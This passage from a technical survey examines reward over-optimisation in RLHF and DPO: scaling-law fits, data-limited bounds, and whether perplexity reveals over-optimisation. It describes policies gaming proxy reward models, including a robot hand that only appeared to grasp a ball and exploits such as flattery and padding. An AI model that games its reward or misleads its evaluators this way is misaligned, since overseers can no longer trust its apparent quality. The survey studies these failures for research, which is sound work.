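Any reward model trained in practice is almost certainly hackable by this definition, because ranking a single pair of policies in the wrong order is enough, however small the difference and however unlikely training is to move from one policy to the other. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls this condition "clearly too restrictive" as a standard for good proxies. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition may be too strict, and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They also discuss a result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) that, under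 certain assumptions about diminishing returns and rising costs, optimising a proxy that leaves out something the true reward depends on can push the true reward down without limit.

These theorems show that quality can decline, but give little information about when the decline starts. For best-of-n, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that, under its conditions, expected gold reward has at most one turning point as n grows, so it may rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. If average quality rises and then starts to drop, a developer therefore has no reason to look for a second, higher peak at larger n.

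### Measuring the peak

Gao and colleagues tested when further optimisation starts to lower quality in practice by optimising a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 100,000 pairs of responses, less 10% held out for testing, and always labelled the response that scored higher under their 6-billion-parameter gold model as the winner. They left out two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters because these did little better than chance.

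They then applied best-of-n and reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and recorded both rewards throughout. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold reward to a variance of 1.

Two simple formulas fitted the gold reward. With $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$,

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a-bd), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a-b\log d).$$

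In both formulas, $a$ sets how fast quality rises at first and $b$ sets how strongly the curve bends back down. Their values differ between methods and can also vary with the proxy's size and training data. The square root appears because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance when the policy is still close to its starting point.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n,

$$R'(d)=a-2bd=0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d=\frac{a}{2b}, \qquad R_{\max}=\frac{a^2}{4b}.$$

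For reinforcement learning,

$$R'(d)=a-b\log d-b=0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d=e^{\,a/b-1}, \qquad R_{\max}=b\,e^{\,a/b-1}.$$

With illustrative constants of $a=1$ and $b=0.2$, gold reward under best-of-n peaks at 1.25 when $d=2.5$, or 6.25 nats. By the formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n, that corresponds to about 1,400 responses per prompt. At 60,000 responses, or about 10 nats, gold reward falls to 1.16, so 43 times as much sampling loses about 7% of the gain. Losing all of it would take 25 nats, or about 200 billion responses. With constants like these, over-optimising with best-of-n wastes a lot of compute but reduces gold reward only modestly.

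In reinforcement learning, the peak's position depends strongly on the ratio $a/b$. The peak is at 55 nats when the ratio is 3 and at about 400 nats when it is 4. Small changes in the quality of a reward model can therefore greatly change how far a policy can safely move, and a KL limit that suited one reward model may be much too high or too low for another.

The evidence for the best-of-n formula is unusually good. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 and found that the curve continued as predicted. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at $d=0$, so it can't be right near the start, but they kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward.

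The curves are also averages over many prompts, and results for a single prompt can look quite different. One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a small, 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 chose the right answer, "A sponge". At n = 100 it chose a description of a tornado, whose proxy reward was nearly four times as high but whose gold reward was negative. At n = 30,000 it chose a remark about potholes, and the gold reward had recovered.

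### What moves the peak?

Larger reward models gave higher gold rewards. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly, and roughly logarithmically, with the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $a$ worked for every size, so the improvement came entirely from a smaller $b$, which made the gold reward peak later and higher.

Gao and colleagues connect these constants to the two kinds of error. Proxy reward grew roughly in proportion to $d$. If random error were the only problem, gold reward would also grow in proportion to $d$, but more slowly, and the difference between the slopes would measure the loss. They attribute the bend that $b$ produces mostly to extremal Goodhart, which would mean that the main advantage of larger reward models is better extrapolation. This interpretation is sensible, but the experiments did not separate the two kinds of error.

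More training comparisons also helped, though the trend was less regular. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely beat chance. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave the same gold reward as one pass, while one pass over 8,000 gave a much higher reward. The 2,000-comparison threshold may be specific to this setup, since Gao and colleagues say it conflicts with some of OpenAI's other internal results.

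Policy size made little difference to over-optimisation. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. The larger policy did not exploit the reward model's flaws sooner, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

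These results suggest that any safe distance in nats depends on the method, since reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward. Best-of-n stays near the starting policy, and its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the result of the one before, and without a penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

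Much of that movement may have nothing to do with the reward. For example, a policy can increase its KL divergence by choosing different synonyms without affecting either score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a lot. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy reward instead, the two looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward, but its gold reward reached a higher peak. A KL divergence of, say, 10 nats therefore means little unless the method is also reported.

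### The same curve without a separate reward model

Many developers now skip the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes the formula given earlier for the best policy under a KL penalty and solves it for the reward, which gives $r=\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one subtracts the score of one response from that of another, so the usual reward-model loss becomes a loss on the policy itself:

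$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

This training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one, measured against the reference model. The policy never generates text during training and no separate model scores its responses, so one might expect over-optimisation to disappear.

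Over-optimisation also occurs in direct alignment algorithms such as DPO, as Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which replace the logarithm of $\sigma$ in DPO's loss with a different function. They tried seven values of $\beta$ for each method, then used GPT-4 to compare the resulting summaries with the ones in the dataset.

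Win rates rose with KL divergence and then fell for all three methods. Many loosely constrained runs peaked after a quarter of one pass over the data. The reinforcement-learning formula of Gao and colleagues fitted the win rates well, with about half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as the formula, so the results are better evidence for the rise and fall than for the exact formula. They also depend on GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold reward. A Gemma 2 model trained on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness gave similar curves, so the pattern is less likely to be specific to Reddit summaries.

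Model size mattered more here than in the experiments with separate reward models. The 1-billion-parameter model over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. This is probably because the policy in these methods also serves as the reward model, so a larger model extrapolates better from the comparisons.

Response length is an obvious possible cause, because DPO is known to make responses longer. Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to the training objective of the 2.8-billion-parameter model. This changed how win rate varied with KL divergence, but win rate still rose and then fell, and the pattern may even have become more pronounced.

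They attribute the problem to the loss, which compares the two responses in each training pair and places no direct constraint on any other response. For example, suppose the reference model assigns equal probability to three possible responses to a prompt, and two labellers disagree about which of the first two is better. A policy that gives those two responses 50% each has the lowest possible loss, but so does one that gives them 5% each and puts 90% on the third, which nobody has judged.

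Rafailov and colleagues found the same drift in a small experiment. They trained a small network to choose paths through a branching tree, using a single comparison between two paths. All three methods moved a substantial share of the probability onto paths outside the data, and often made both compared paths less likely.

In *online* DPO, the policy generates new responses during training, and a judge model picks the better of each pair. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied this method on creative writing. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes for stories provided the gold verdicts. Smaller judges learned to imitate it. Some wrote out their reasoning before each verdict, and others answered directly.

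In one run, a more accurate judge raised the policy's peak quality but did not prevent a later decline. The reasoning judge had 4 billion parameters and agreed with the gold model on 83.2% of held-out story pairs, up from 60.0% before it was trained. The policy trained with this judge climbed to a gold rating of 803, on a scale computed from pairwise comparisons, and then dropped to 501. A policy trained with the untrained judge never reached such a peak, but it was rated 542 when the first policy had fallen to 501, so the less accurate judge had produced the slightly better policy by that point.

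In the study, the reasoning judges were more accurate than the direct ones on held-out stories, but the direct judges usually produced better policies. The two kinds were also trained by different methods, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. As in the length example, a judge's accuracy on familiar text is weak evidence of how well it will score the text a policy later writes.

### How much optimisation can a dataset support?

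Gao and colleagues found no clean rule linking the peak to the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}.$$

The smaller of $K$ and $\log M$ limits the improvement. With plenty of data, quality improves with more optimisation, in proportion to $\sqrt{K}$. Once $K$ passes roughly $\log M$, the policy can no longer learn from the data which responses are better.

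They derive the rule from a simplified model. Every possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a share $p$ of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. The comparisons reveal which of two responses has the higher reward. The starting policy knows nothing about rewards, so its gain $\Delta$ over the average response is zero. Whatever way the developer finds to use the comparisons, the gain can't exceed

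$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The proof treats the budget and the data separately. For the budget, it uses a standard inequality that bounds how much the average of a quantity can change when a distribution moves by at most $K$ nats. For normally distributed rewards it gives, for every positive number $t$,

$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. No policy within the budget can exceed this bound, even with perfect knowledge of the rewards.

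The data bound follows from the number of responses compared. Each comparison involves two responses, so $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about responses that were never compared, so choosing one brings no expected gain. At best, the policy finds the best of about $2pM$ responses. If their qualities are independent normal draws with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best exceeds the average by at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2pM)}$.

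Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can get close to this ceiling by comparing every pair in a group of about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, which gives their full ranking. Noisy labels change the constants in the rule but not its form.

Suppose that 1% of responses are relevant to a typical prompt. The bound then gives:

| Comparisons | Budget beyond which data set the limit (nats) | Highest possible gain (standard deviations) |
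|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| 100,000 | 7.6 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.9 | 4.5 |

Each tenfold increase in data supports only about 2.3 more nats of optimisation and adds about half a standard deviation to the ceiling.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The comparisons ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy they ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 responses on 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold reward along the curve. With the smallest proxy and noise-free labels, four possible growth rules explained the following shares of the variation in that peak:

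| Growth of the peak with $M$ | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\log M}$ | 99.2% |
| $\log M$ | 99.0% |
| $\sqrt{M}$ | 80.3% |
| $M$ | 57.1% |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, but they are much less decisive between $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$. The square-root form did significantly better for the two larger proxies with noise-free labels, while $\log M$ did very slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The team also added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Some of the improvement may therefore come more from the variety of prompts than from the number of comparisons.

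Aouad and colleagues recommend a budget $K$ that grows in step with $\log(pM)$, because a smaller one misses possible improvement and a larger one risks over-optimisation. The advice is more useful for adjusting a budget than for choosing one from scratch, because nobody knows $p$, which represents how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to others. A developer who has already found a good stopping point and then collects ten times as much data could try raising the budget by two or three nats. This applies only to best-of-n or to an ideal policy under a KL constraint. Reinforcement learning improves less per nat of divergence, so the same number of nats would probably stop it too early.

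The theory also explains why gains run out, but not why they reverse. In the simplified model, the ideal proxy is the best possible estimate of gold reward given the comparisons, so it never systematically overrates a kind of response, and extra optimisation brings no gain but does no harm. A trained reward model does overrate some unfamiliar responses, as in the length example, which causes the decline. The experiments measured the height of the peak but did not test whether its position moves as $\log M$. They also did not involve human labellers or train the policy.

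### What a synthetic gold reward leaves out

All of these curves use a model's judgements in place of people's, so the experiments leave out one source of failure. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can also exploit the gap between what labellers choose and what people want. They cite an earlier experiment in which a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to place itself so that it only *appeared* to grasp a ball. The evaluators approved, so even a perfect model of their choices would have scored the behaviour highly.

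The sponge riddle is a small example of this. The gold model gave the correct answer, "A sponge", 0.48 and the wrong answer about potholes 0.55, so a graph of gold reward would show the change as an improvement. If labels favour confident or flattering answers in the same way, gold reward can keep rising after the text has become worse for readers, so quality may peak before gold reward does.

The synthetic setup may also understate or overstate the damage in ways that are hard to predict. A proxy and a gold model that share an architecture and similar training data may make similar mistakes, which would hide some of the damage. The policies in the 2022 experiments were GPT-3 models, which were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas may not hold for systems that can do so.

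## Does perplexity reveal over-optimisation?

Perplexity is easier to track throughout training than gold reward, which is expensive to measure, because it needs only some text and a language model to score it. It rises sharply when a policy's language breaks down, but it can miss problems in fluent text, such as padding and flattery. It also often falls as a policy's output becomes less varied, so an over-optimised policy can have a lower perplexity than the model it started from.

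### Three measurements with the same name

A rise in perplexity means different things depending on whether the reference model scores the policy's responses, an unrelated model scores them, or the policy scores human text.

A rise in perplexity under the reference model means that the policy now writes text the reference model would rarely have written. Gibberish raises perplexity, but so does a useful change, such as answering in a format that the supervised examples never used.

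Perplexity under an unrelated model can reveal changes that perplexity under the reference model misses. For example, if the supervised examples were full of one stock phrase, the reference model learned to give it a high probability, so perplexity under that model barely changes if the policy starts to overuse the phrase. An unrelated model may give the phrase a much lower probability, in which case its perplexity would rise more. Its perplexity also reflects its unfamiliarity with the task, so changes during training are more informative than the level.

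A rise in the policy's perplexity on human text means that it assigns less probability to what people write. Its output may have narrowed, or it may have forgotten part of what it learned in pretraining. Some developers counter this forgetting by mixing pretraining text into RLHF. The policy may also have specialised. A model trained to write short, polite answers will probably predict forum arguments less well than before, but that doesn't make it less useful to its users.

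Scoring a model's responses without their prompts is an easy mistake to make, and it can inflate the perplexity of short texts. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) first scored very short stories this way in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*. The opening tokens of a text are hard to predict without context, and a short text has few other tokens to bring down the average. One model's response was the single word "Silence", which scored 6.2 nats per token, a perplexity of nearly 500. The researchers then put the prompt before each story and averaged over the story's tokens only.

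### Divergence and entropy can cancel out

The KL divergence equals the average negative log probability of the policy's responses under the reference model, minus the policy's entropy. Moving the entropy to the other side and dividing by the average response length of $L$ tokens gives

$$\log \mathrm{PPL}_{\text{ref}} \;=\; \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}{L} + \frac{H(\pi)}{L} \;=\; k + h.$$

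Here $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy per response, $k$ is the divergence per token and $h$ is the entropy per token. The identity holds when responses are sampled from the policy's own probabilities and perplexity is computed over all their tokens together.

At the start of training the policy is the reference model, so $k$ is zero and perplexity depends only on the reference model's entropy per token, $h_0$. Later, perplexity exceeds its starting value only if

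$$k > h_0 - h.$$

In other words, the divergence per token has to exceed the fall in entropy per token. The first two rows below use invented figures. The third is based on Stiennon and colleagues' over-optimised policy, which had reached 250 nats of divergence. It spreads those nats over 48 tokens, the project's upper limit for summaries, and assumes an entropy of 0.8.

| Model | Entropy per token | KL per token | Log perplexity | Perplexity |
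|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 7.4 |
| Narrower policy | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 5.5 |
| Policy writing broken summaries | 0.8 | 5.2 | 6.0 | about 400 |

The narrower policy is far from the reference model, yet its perplexity has improved. Perplexity would reveal the broken summaries whatever entropy we assume, because entropy can't be negative, so a divergence of 5.2 nats per token puts the perplexity above 180.

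A large total divergence can also fail to show up in perplexity when responses are long, because perplexity is based on a per-token average. If the same 250 nats were spread over 400-token answers, the divergence would be only about 0.6 nats per token. With an entropy of 0.8 nats per token, perplexity would be 4.2, well below its starting value.

Narrowing has the opposite effect when the policy scores human text. Suppose people use each of the two possible responses in the earlier example half the time. A policy that gives them 50% each has an average negative log probability of 0.69 nats on the human responses. For a policy that has shifted to 90% and 10%, the average is 1.20 nats, and for one that always gives the same response it is infinite, because the other response has no probability. This measurement is therefore better at detecting lost variety, though it can't distinguish harmful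 narrowing from a sensible preference for the better response.

### Fluent damage can lower perplexity

Exploits that consist of ordinary words, such as the apologies in Huang and colleagues' example, may not raise perplexity. Imagine a 200-token response that averages 1.5 nats per token under the reference model, a perplexity of 4.5. The policy replaces 12 of those tokens with an apology. The first token is unexpected and adds 7 nats, but the other 11 complete a stock phrase and add only 0.5 nats each. The average falls to 1.47 nats and the perplexity to 4.4, even though the exploit is blatant.

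Repetition has a stronger effect. Suppose a 20-token sentence has an average loss of 2 nats per token when it first appears and 0.1 nats per token each time it recurs, because the model can predict a sentence already in its context. Ten copies in a row average 0.29 nats per token, a perplexity of 1.3. Models do produce text like this. Stiennon and colleagues note that beam search, which looks for high-probability text, can lead to repetition. They cite *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* by Holtzman and colleagues (2019), a well-known study of the problem.

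False statements can be predictable too. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, points out that internet text contains many false claims, which language models may learn to imitate. A popular misconception may well have lower perplexity than an accurate but unusual correction.

The underlying reason is that the most probable text is rarely a representative one. Consider 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The single most probable sequence is 100 heads, but nobody would expect to see it. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) gives the general definition. A text $x$ is typical of a distribution if its negative log probability is close to the distribution's entropy $H$, that is, if

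$$\big|-\log P(x) - H\big| < \epsilon$$

for some small $\epsilon$. For the coin, $H$ is 67 nats and the sequence of 100 heads has a negative log probability of only 51 nats, so that sequence is too probable to be typical. The most probable text is a typical sample only when entropy is extremely low.

Nik Khah and Bahreini cite earlier findings that human writing is not among the most probable text under a model, and that generated text gets worse at both extremes of probability. These findings suggest checking for unusually low perplexity as well as unusually high. This check would catch the repeated sentence and the narrower policy in the table. It would still miss a policy with an entropy of 0.8 and a divergence of 1.2 nats per token, because its perplexity equals the reference model's 7.4. It would also raise many false alarms, because entropy often falls in successful training runs.

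### Lost diversity

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared a supervised 7-billion-parameter model with a policy trained from it by RLHF, using the same Reddit posts and comparisons as Stiennon and colleagues. Each model wrote 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. The researchers measured how varied the summaries were by the number of distinct word sequences, the similarity of their meanings according to a sentence-encoding model, and how often sentences contradicted or implied one another.

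RLHF greatly reduced the variety of summaries of the same post on the first two measures, but made no meaningful difference on the third. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike. Best-of-16 sampling with a reward model did not reduce variety across posts on the measures of wording and meaning, so using a reward model can't by itself explain that loss.

The RLHF policy also wrote better summaries. GPT-4 preferred them to human-written ones more often than it preferred the supervised model's, both on Reddit posts and on news articles that neither model had trained on. Lost diversity therefore doesn't show that quality has passed its peak. It is a common side effect of RLHF, and the survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists low output entropy as a general characteristic of RLHF models.

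The KL penalty is meant to discourage this narrowing, but when Kirk and colleagues raised its weight, summaries of a given post became even less varied and performance fell. They found no meaningful differences in variety on instruction-following tasks, perhaps because their measures suit short outputs and these answers were longer.

Researchers disagree about which stage of training most reduces the diversity of a model's outputs. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO, a form of preference training, reduced it. In that work, for between 40% and 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, all the answers to a given question meant the same thing after alignment. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite a different study in which supervised fine-tuning was a major source of the loss. *Fine-Tuning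 Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning can increase or decrease diversity, depending on the model and dataset.

The studies may disagree partly because they define diversity differently. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes the variety of a model's next-token predictions from the variety of its finished outputs and reports that supervised and reward-based training affect them differently. Entropy and perplexity depend only on token probabilities, so they can fail to detect when a policy repeats the same ideas in different words.

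*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of both kinds of collapse. A model asked five times for a joke about drinking gave five wordings of one pun about why scientists don't trust atoms. When asked five times for a joke about cars, it told the same joke about a fork in the road, word for word. Each joke is fluent English, so scoring them one at a time would not reveal the repetition.

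### Does a more probable response tend to be a better one?

Stiennon and colleagues compared log probability with human judgement directly. They took pairs of summaries that the same model had written for the same text, and used supervised models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to compute the log probability of each summary. The table shows how often labellers preferred the more probable summary. For comparison, it shows how often they preferred the one with the higher reward-model score and how often they preferred the longer one.

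| Model that wrote both summaries | Log probability, 1.3B scorer | Log probability, 6.7B scorer | 6.7B reward model | Longer summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B supervised, Reddit posts | 58.7% | 61.9% | 70.8% | 54.4% |
| 6.7B supervised, Reddit posts | 54.5% | 54.3% | 69.7% | 56.9% |
| 6.7B trained by RLHF, Reddit posts | 48.0% | 47.3% | 62.3% | 55.8% |
| 6.7B supervised, news articles | 45.7% | 47.6% | 66.5% | 62.4% |

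For the RLHF policy's summaries, log probability predicted labellers' preferences no better than chance. The standard errors are about 2 points, so the figures don't show that labellers preferred less probable summaries. The reward model's agreement with labellers had also fallen, but it was still clearly better than chance.

Agreement had already dropped to 54% for the larger supervised model, and it was below 50% on news articles without RLHF, so RLHF alone does not explain why log probability became uninformative. A simpler explanation is that log probability helps to separate clumsy summaries from fluent ones, and helps little once nearly all of them are fluent.

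These figures may also understate what perplexity can do. On Reddit posts, the more probable summary was the longer one in only 26% to 30% of comparisons. The team probably summed log probabilities, which would explain this pattern because each extra token lowers the total. Perplexity averages over tokens, so it has no such built-in penalty. Labellers tended to choose longer summaries, so using totals would have made log probability match their choices less often. The more probable summary also had more wording copied from the post in 59% to 64% of these comparisons.

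The experiment compares pairs of summaries from one model, and labellers preferred the summaries from the RLHF policy in the table to those written by humans. The results show that perplexity is unlikely to identify the better of two decent responses. They are much weaker evidence of whether average perplexity would rise as a policy began to break down.

### What happens to perplexity during training?

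In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022) used perplexity to measure naturalness in a task where a policy continues film reviews and a sentiment classifier rewards positive continuations. Without a KL penalty, the policy easily reached a high reward, but perplexity rose. They describe the measure as "Perplexity (GPT-2)", which could mean either that a separate GPT-2 model scored the continuations or that the trained GPT-2 policy scored human-written reviews. The rise could therefore mean that the policy's output had become strange or that the policy had become worse at predicting ordinary reviews, though either would be a reason to look more closely.

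*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tracked a measure closely related to perplexity during training. It counted the tokens in each response that the behaviour policy, a model representing the kind of responses the reward model was trained on, would almost never have chosen. With standard methods, the count rose sharply as the policy over-optimised. This is good evidence that over-optimisation can push a policy towards improbable tokens.

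However, a count of improbable tokens can be more sensitive than perplexity. If the reference model gives one token in a 200-token response a probability of one in a million, that token has a negative log-probability of 13.8 nats but raises the average by only about 0.07 nats, which increases perplexity by about 7%. Random variation between batches of responses could hide a change of that size.

Nik Khah and Bahreini measured perplexity after each stage of training in two families of open 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. The models wrote 1,389 very short stories, and the other family's base model scored each one. Converted from nats to perplexity, the scores for Zephyr's stories fell from 8.2 for the base model to 4.9 after supervised fine-tuning, and were 5.0 after DPO. For OLMo-2, the figures were 6.8, 5.7 and 5.9. Nearly all of the change came from supervised fine-tuning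 rather than preference training.

The researchers also scored each story with its own family's fully trained model and subtracted its score under that family's base model. For OLMo-2, this difference fell from −0.12 nats per token after supervised fine-tuning to −0.57 after DPO, so the stories kept moving towards the family's own style while their perplexity under an outside model barely changed. Part of this is automatic, because a model gives high probability to its own output, but neither scoring model wrote the stories from these two stages. The experiment did not test for over-optimisation, but it shows that perplexity under an outside model can stay flat while the text keeps changing.

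### Is it still worth using as an alarm?

The strongest argument for perplexity is that it takes almost no extra compute. A trainer that applies a KL penalty already computes the reference model's log probability for every response, and perplexity under the reference model can be calculated from those values. It needs no labels and runs automatically, which is useful when nobody has time to read samples from dozens of training runs. Any reasonable perplexity threshold would have flagged the broken summaries.

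A perplexity alarm might not give early warning. Under Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, quality may peak at about 55 nats of KL divergence with one reward model and at about 400 with a somewhat better one. If we assume, for illustration, 200-token responses with an entropy of 0.8 nats per token, perplexity at the peak would be 2.9 in the first case and 16.4 in the second. If the reference model's perplexity is 7.4, an alarm set slightly above that level would go off after quality had peaked in the first case and while it was still improving in the second. The problem doesn't depend on these particular numbers, because quality doesn't peak at any fixed perplexity.

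A developer could learn more from the same data by plotting divergence and entropy separately. The narrower policy in the first table has a reassuring perplexity of 5.5, but the separate figures show that it has diverged by 0.9 nats per token and lost more than half of its entropy. Either way, it remains unclear whether the divergence is harmful.

Perplexity has even less to detect with best-of-n sampling, because the method rarely selects broken text. Lambert notes that too much RLHF can also make a model verbose, sycophantic or rigid without any measurable reward hacking. A model with any of these faults can still write smooth, predictable prose.

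### People's taste for typical text

Reward models can also learn to favour low perplexity directly. Zhang and colleagues looked for what they call typicality bias, people's preference for familiar wording, in HelpSteer, a dataset of responses that people rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. The odds that people rated the more probable response as more helpful rose by 42% to 47% for each standard deviation of difference in average log probability, depending on which of two base models computed it.

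In four other datasets, the preferred response was the more probable one in about 52% to 62% of pairs. This tendency held across all five base models, though it was sometimes small, and it was weakest in Stiennon and colleagues' summary comparisons, at 52% to 56%. People may have good reasons for some of these choices, since responses matched for correctness can still differ in clarity or organisation. One of the datasets also uses GPT-4's judgements instead of people's.

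Zhang and colleagues model the bias by splitting the learned reward into true usefulness and a bonus for typical text:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x) + \epsilon(x).$$

The weight $\alpha$ measures the strength of the bias, and $\epsilon(x)$ is an error that is the same for every response to a prompt. In the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, the bonus becomes $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\alpha/\beta}$, and $\epsilon(x)$ cancels because it affects every response equally. The result is

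$$\pi^{\star}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If $\alpha$ is positive, the exponent is greater than 1 and exaggerates the differences between the reference model's probabilities. Suppose three jokes are equally good and the reference model gives them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. With an exponent of 3, the policy's probabilities are 88.5%, 11.1% and 0.4%. Perplexity under the reference model falls because the policy produces the most probable joke much more often.

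Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 and 0.65 with the two base models, but they used the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole response. For a 100-token response, 0.57 on the average is equivalent to 0.0057 on the total. The exponent is then only 1.11 with $\beta$ at 0.05, the weight Kirk and colleagues used, and 2.1 with $\beta$ at 0.005. Typicality bias therefore has the most influence when the KL penalty is weak. Over-optimisation is also most likely then, so the bias lowers perplexity when a developer would be looking for a rise.

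More data would not necessarily help. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* points out that even a perfectly estimated reward can keep the bias, because the bias is part of the preferences the reward model is supposed to learn.

### When fluency becomes part of the reward

If gibberish has high perplexity, a developer might discourage it by rewarding low perplexity, adding $\lambda \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ to the reward, where $\lambda$ sets how much fluency counts. As with typicality bias, this narrows the policy, because the exponent on $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ becomes $1+\lambda/\beta$, with $\lambda$ in place of $\alpha$.

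Writing out the KL penalty in the standard objective shows why:

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;=\; \mathbb{E}[r] \;+\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}[\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}] \;+\; \beta H(\pi).$$

The standard objective already rewards fluency, with a weight of $\beta$, and balances this with an equally weighted bonus for entropy. An extra fluency score upsets the balance. If a developer replaces the KL penalty with the fluency score, the objective has no entropy bonus, and the best policy always gives the single response with the highest combined score. In the example of the three equally good jokes, it would tell the first one every time.

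A fluency score does work against broken text. A 48-token summary like those from Stiennon and colleagues' over-optimised policy has a total negative log probability of about 288 nats at 6 nats per token, compared with 96 for an ordinary summary of the same length at 2 nats per token. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the broken summary loses 19 more points of reward than the ordinary one, and few exploits could make up that difference. Optimisation then shifts towards exploits that read smoothly, such as padding, vagueness and flattery, which are harder to notice.

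The policy can also exploit the fluency score. If the score is a total over tokens, each token lowers the reward, so the policy benefits from stopping early. At 2 nats per token and $\lambda = 0.1$, a 100-token answer loses 20 points and a 10-token answer loses 2, so a curt refusal may score higher than a full explanation. The KL penalty has less of this problem because it is zero for a token to which the policy and the reference model give the same probability. If the fluency score is an average per token, the policy can raise it with stock phrases and repetition, and ten copies of one sentence would score very well.

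Perplexity stops being an independent check once it is part of the reward, because a low value may only show that the policy has optimised it. As a related precaution, Ramamurthy and colleagues' benchmark evaluates each task with a mixture of measures so that a policy can't do well by exploiting a single one.

Computing perplexity with a different language model may not make the check much more independent. In Stiennon and colleagues' experiments on Reddit posts, the 1.3-billion- and 6.7-billion-parameter supervised models agreed on which of two summaries was more probable in 90% to 93% of comparisons. Those two models had similar training, so a model from a different family might agree less often, but different language models will often predict the same text well.

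## Do human win rates reveal it?

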